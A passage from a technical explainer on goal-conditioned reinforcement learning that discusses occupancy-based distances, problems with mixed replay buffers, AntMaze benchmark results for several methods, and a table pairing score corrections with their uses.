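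The theory assumes discrete states, and in a continuous state space the goal's score with itself is a problem. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) explains that counting the present step puts nonzero probability on the exact current state, so the occupancy has no density there. If the count starts at the next step, an agent that always moves on may have zero occupancy for the state it has just left. The one-step method largely avoids this problem because its distance from a goal to itself is zero by construction and it learns $c(g)$ from the scores of other anchors.

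A mixed buffer causes another difficulty because the formula with $H$ holds for one fixed policy, but the buffer contains data from agents with many different goals. Suppose the recorded agents that left $s$ usually went to $g$ and stayed, so the occupancy of $g$ starting from $s$ is 0.9. Many of the agents recorded at $g$ were only passing through, so the average occupancy of $g$ starting from $g$ is 0.5. The difference in scores is then −0.59, which can't be a distance because distances are never negative.

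Myers and colleagues tested both methods on AntMaze, where an agent learns only from recordings of a four-legged robot. The table shows success rates in percent for the small maze and for two sets of recordings from the large one. Quasimetric RL is an earlier method that uses the same kind of network to learn a different distance.

| Recordings | One-step | Two-step | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL |
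|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 90.3 | 97.0 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| large-play | 68.0 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 48.6 |
| large-diverse | 74.5 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 |

Removing the normalizer can't explain the substantial gain of about 20 points on the large maze, because the agent always had one commanded goal, and for a fixed goal the successor distance ranks actions exactly as the original score does. The quasimetric network, which helps the agent combine pieces of different recordings, is the more likely cause. In a two-dimensional navigation task designed to require this, the new method reached about 80% of goals and the best earlier method about 50%. But the network can't be the whole explanation, because Quasimetric RL did little or no better than contrastive RL on the large maze.

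The loss may also have differed. The contrastive success rates are identical to those Eysenbach and colleagues reported for an agent with five critics and the binary loss. Neither experiment tested whether the distances ranked different goals correctly, which is where removing the normalizer should matter most.

### Matching the remedy to the use

| Use of the score | Suitable choice | Main cost or remaining problem |
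|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action for one goal | No correction | Errors in the critic itself remain |
| Measuring how much an action favours a goal | Keep replay negatives | Scores for rare goals are unreliable |
| Choosing the goal where the agent will spend more time | Correct the loss, or add back $\log q(g)$ | Needs the frequency or density of each goal |
| Comparing regions, such as "in the bin" and "on the shelf" | Add up $e^f$ over stored states in each region | Needs many stored examples of each region |
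| Planning through waypoints, or one arrival threshold for all goals | Successor distance | Ignores whether the agent can stay at the goal |
| Limiting extreme scores for rare goals | Mixed or power-smoothed negatives | Part of the normalizer remains |
| Comparing goals with a critic trained on the backward loss | Rescale each goal so that $e^f$ averages 1, then add $\log p(g)$ | Needs many anchors for each goal, and goal frequencies |
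| Rewarding progress towards one goal | Reward the change in score | Anchor offsets don't cancel |
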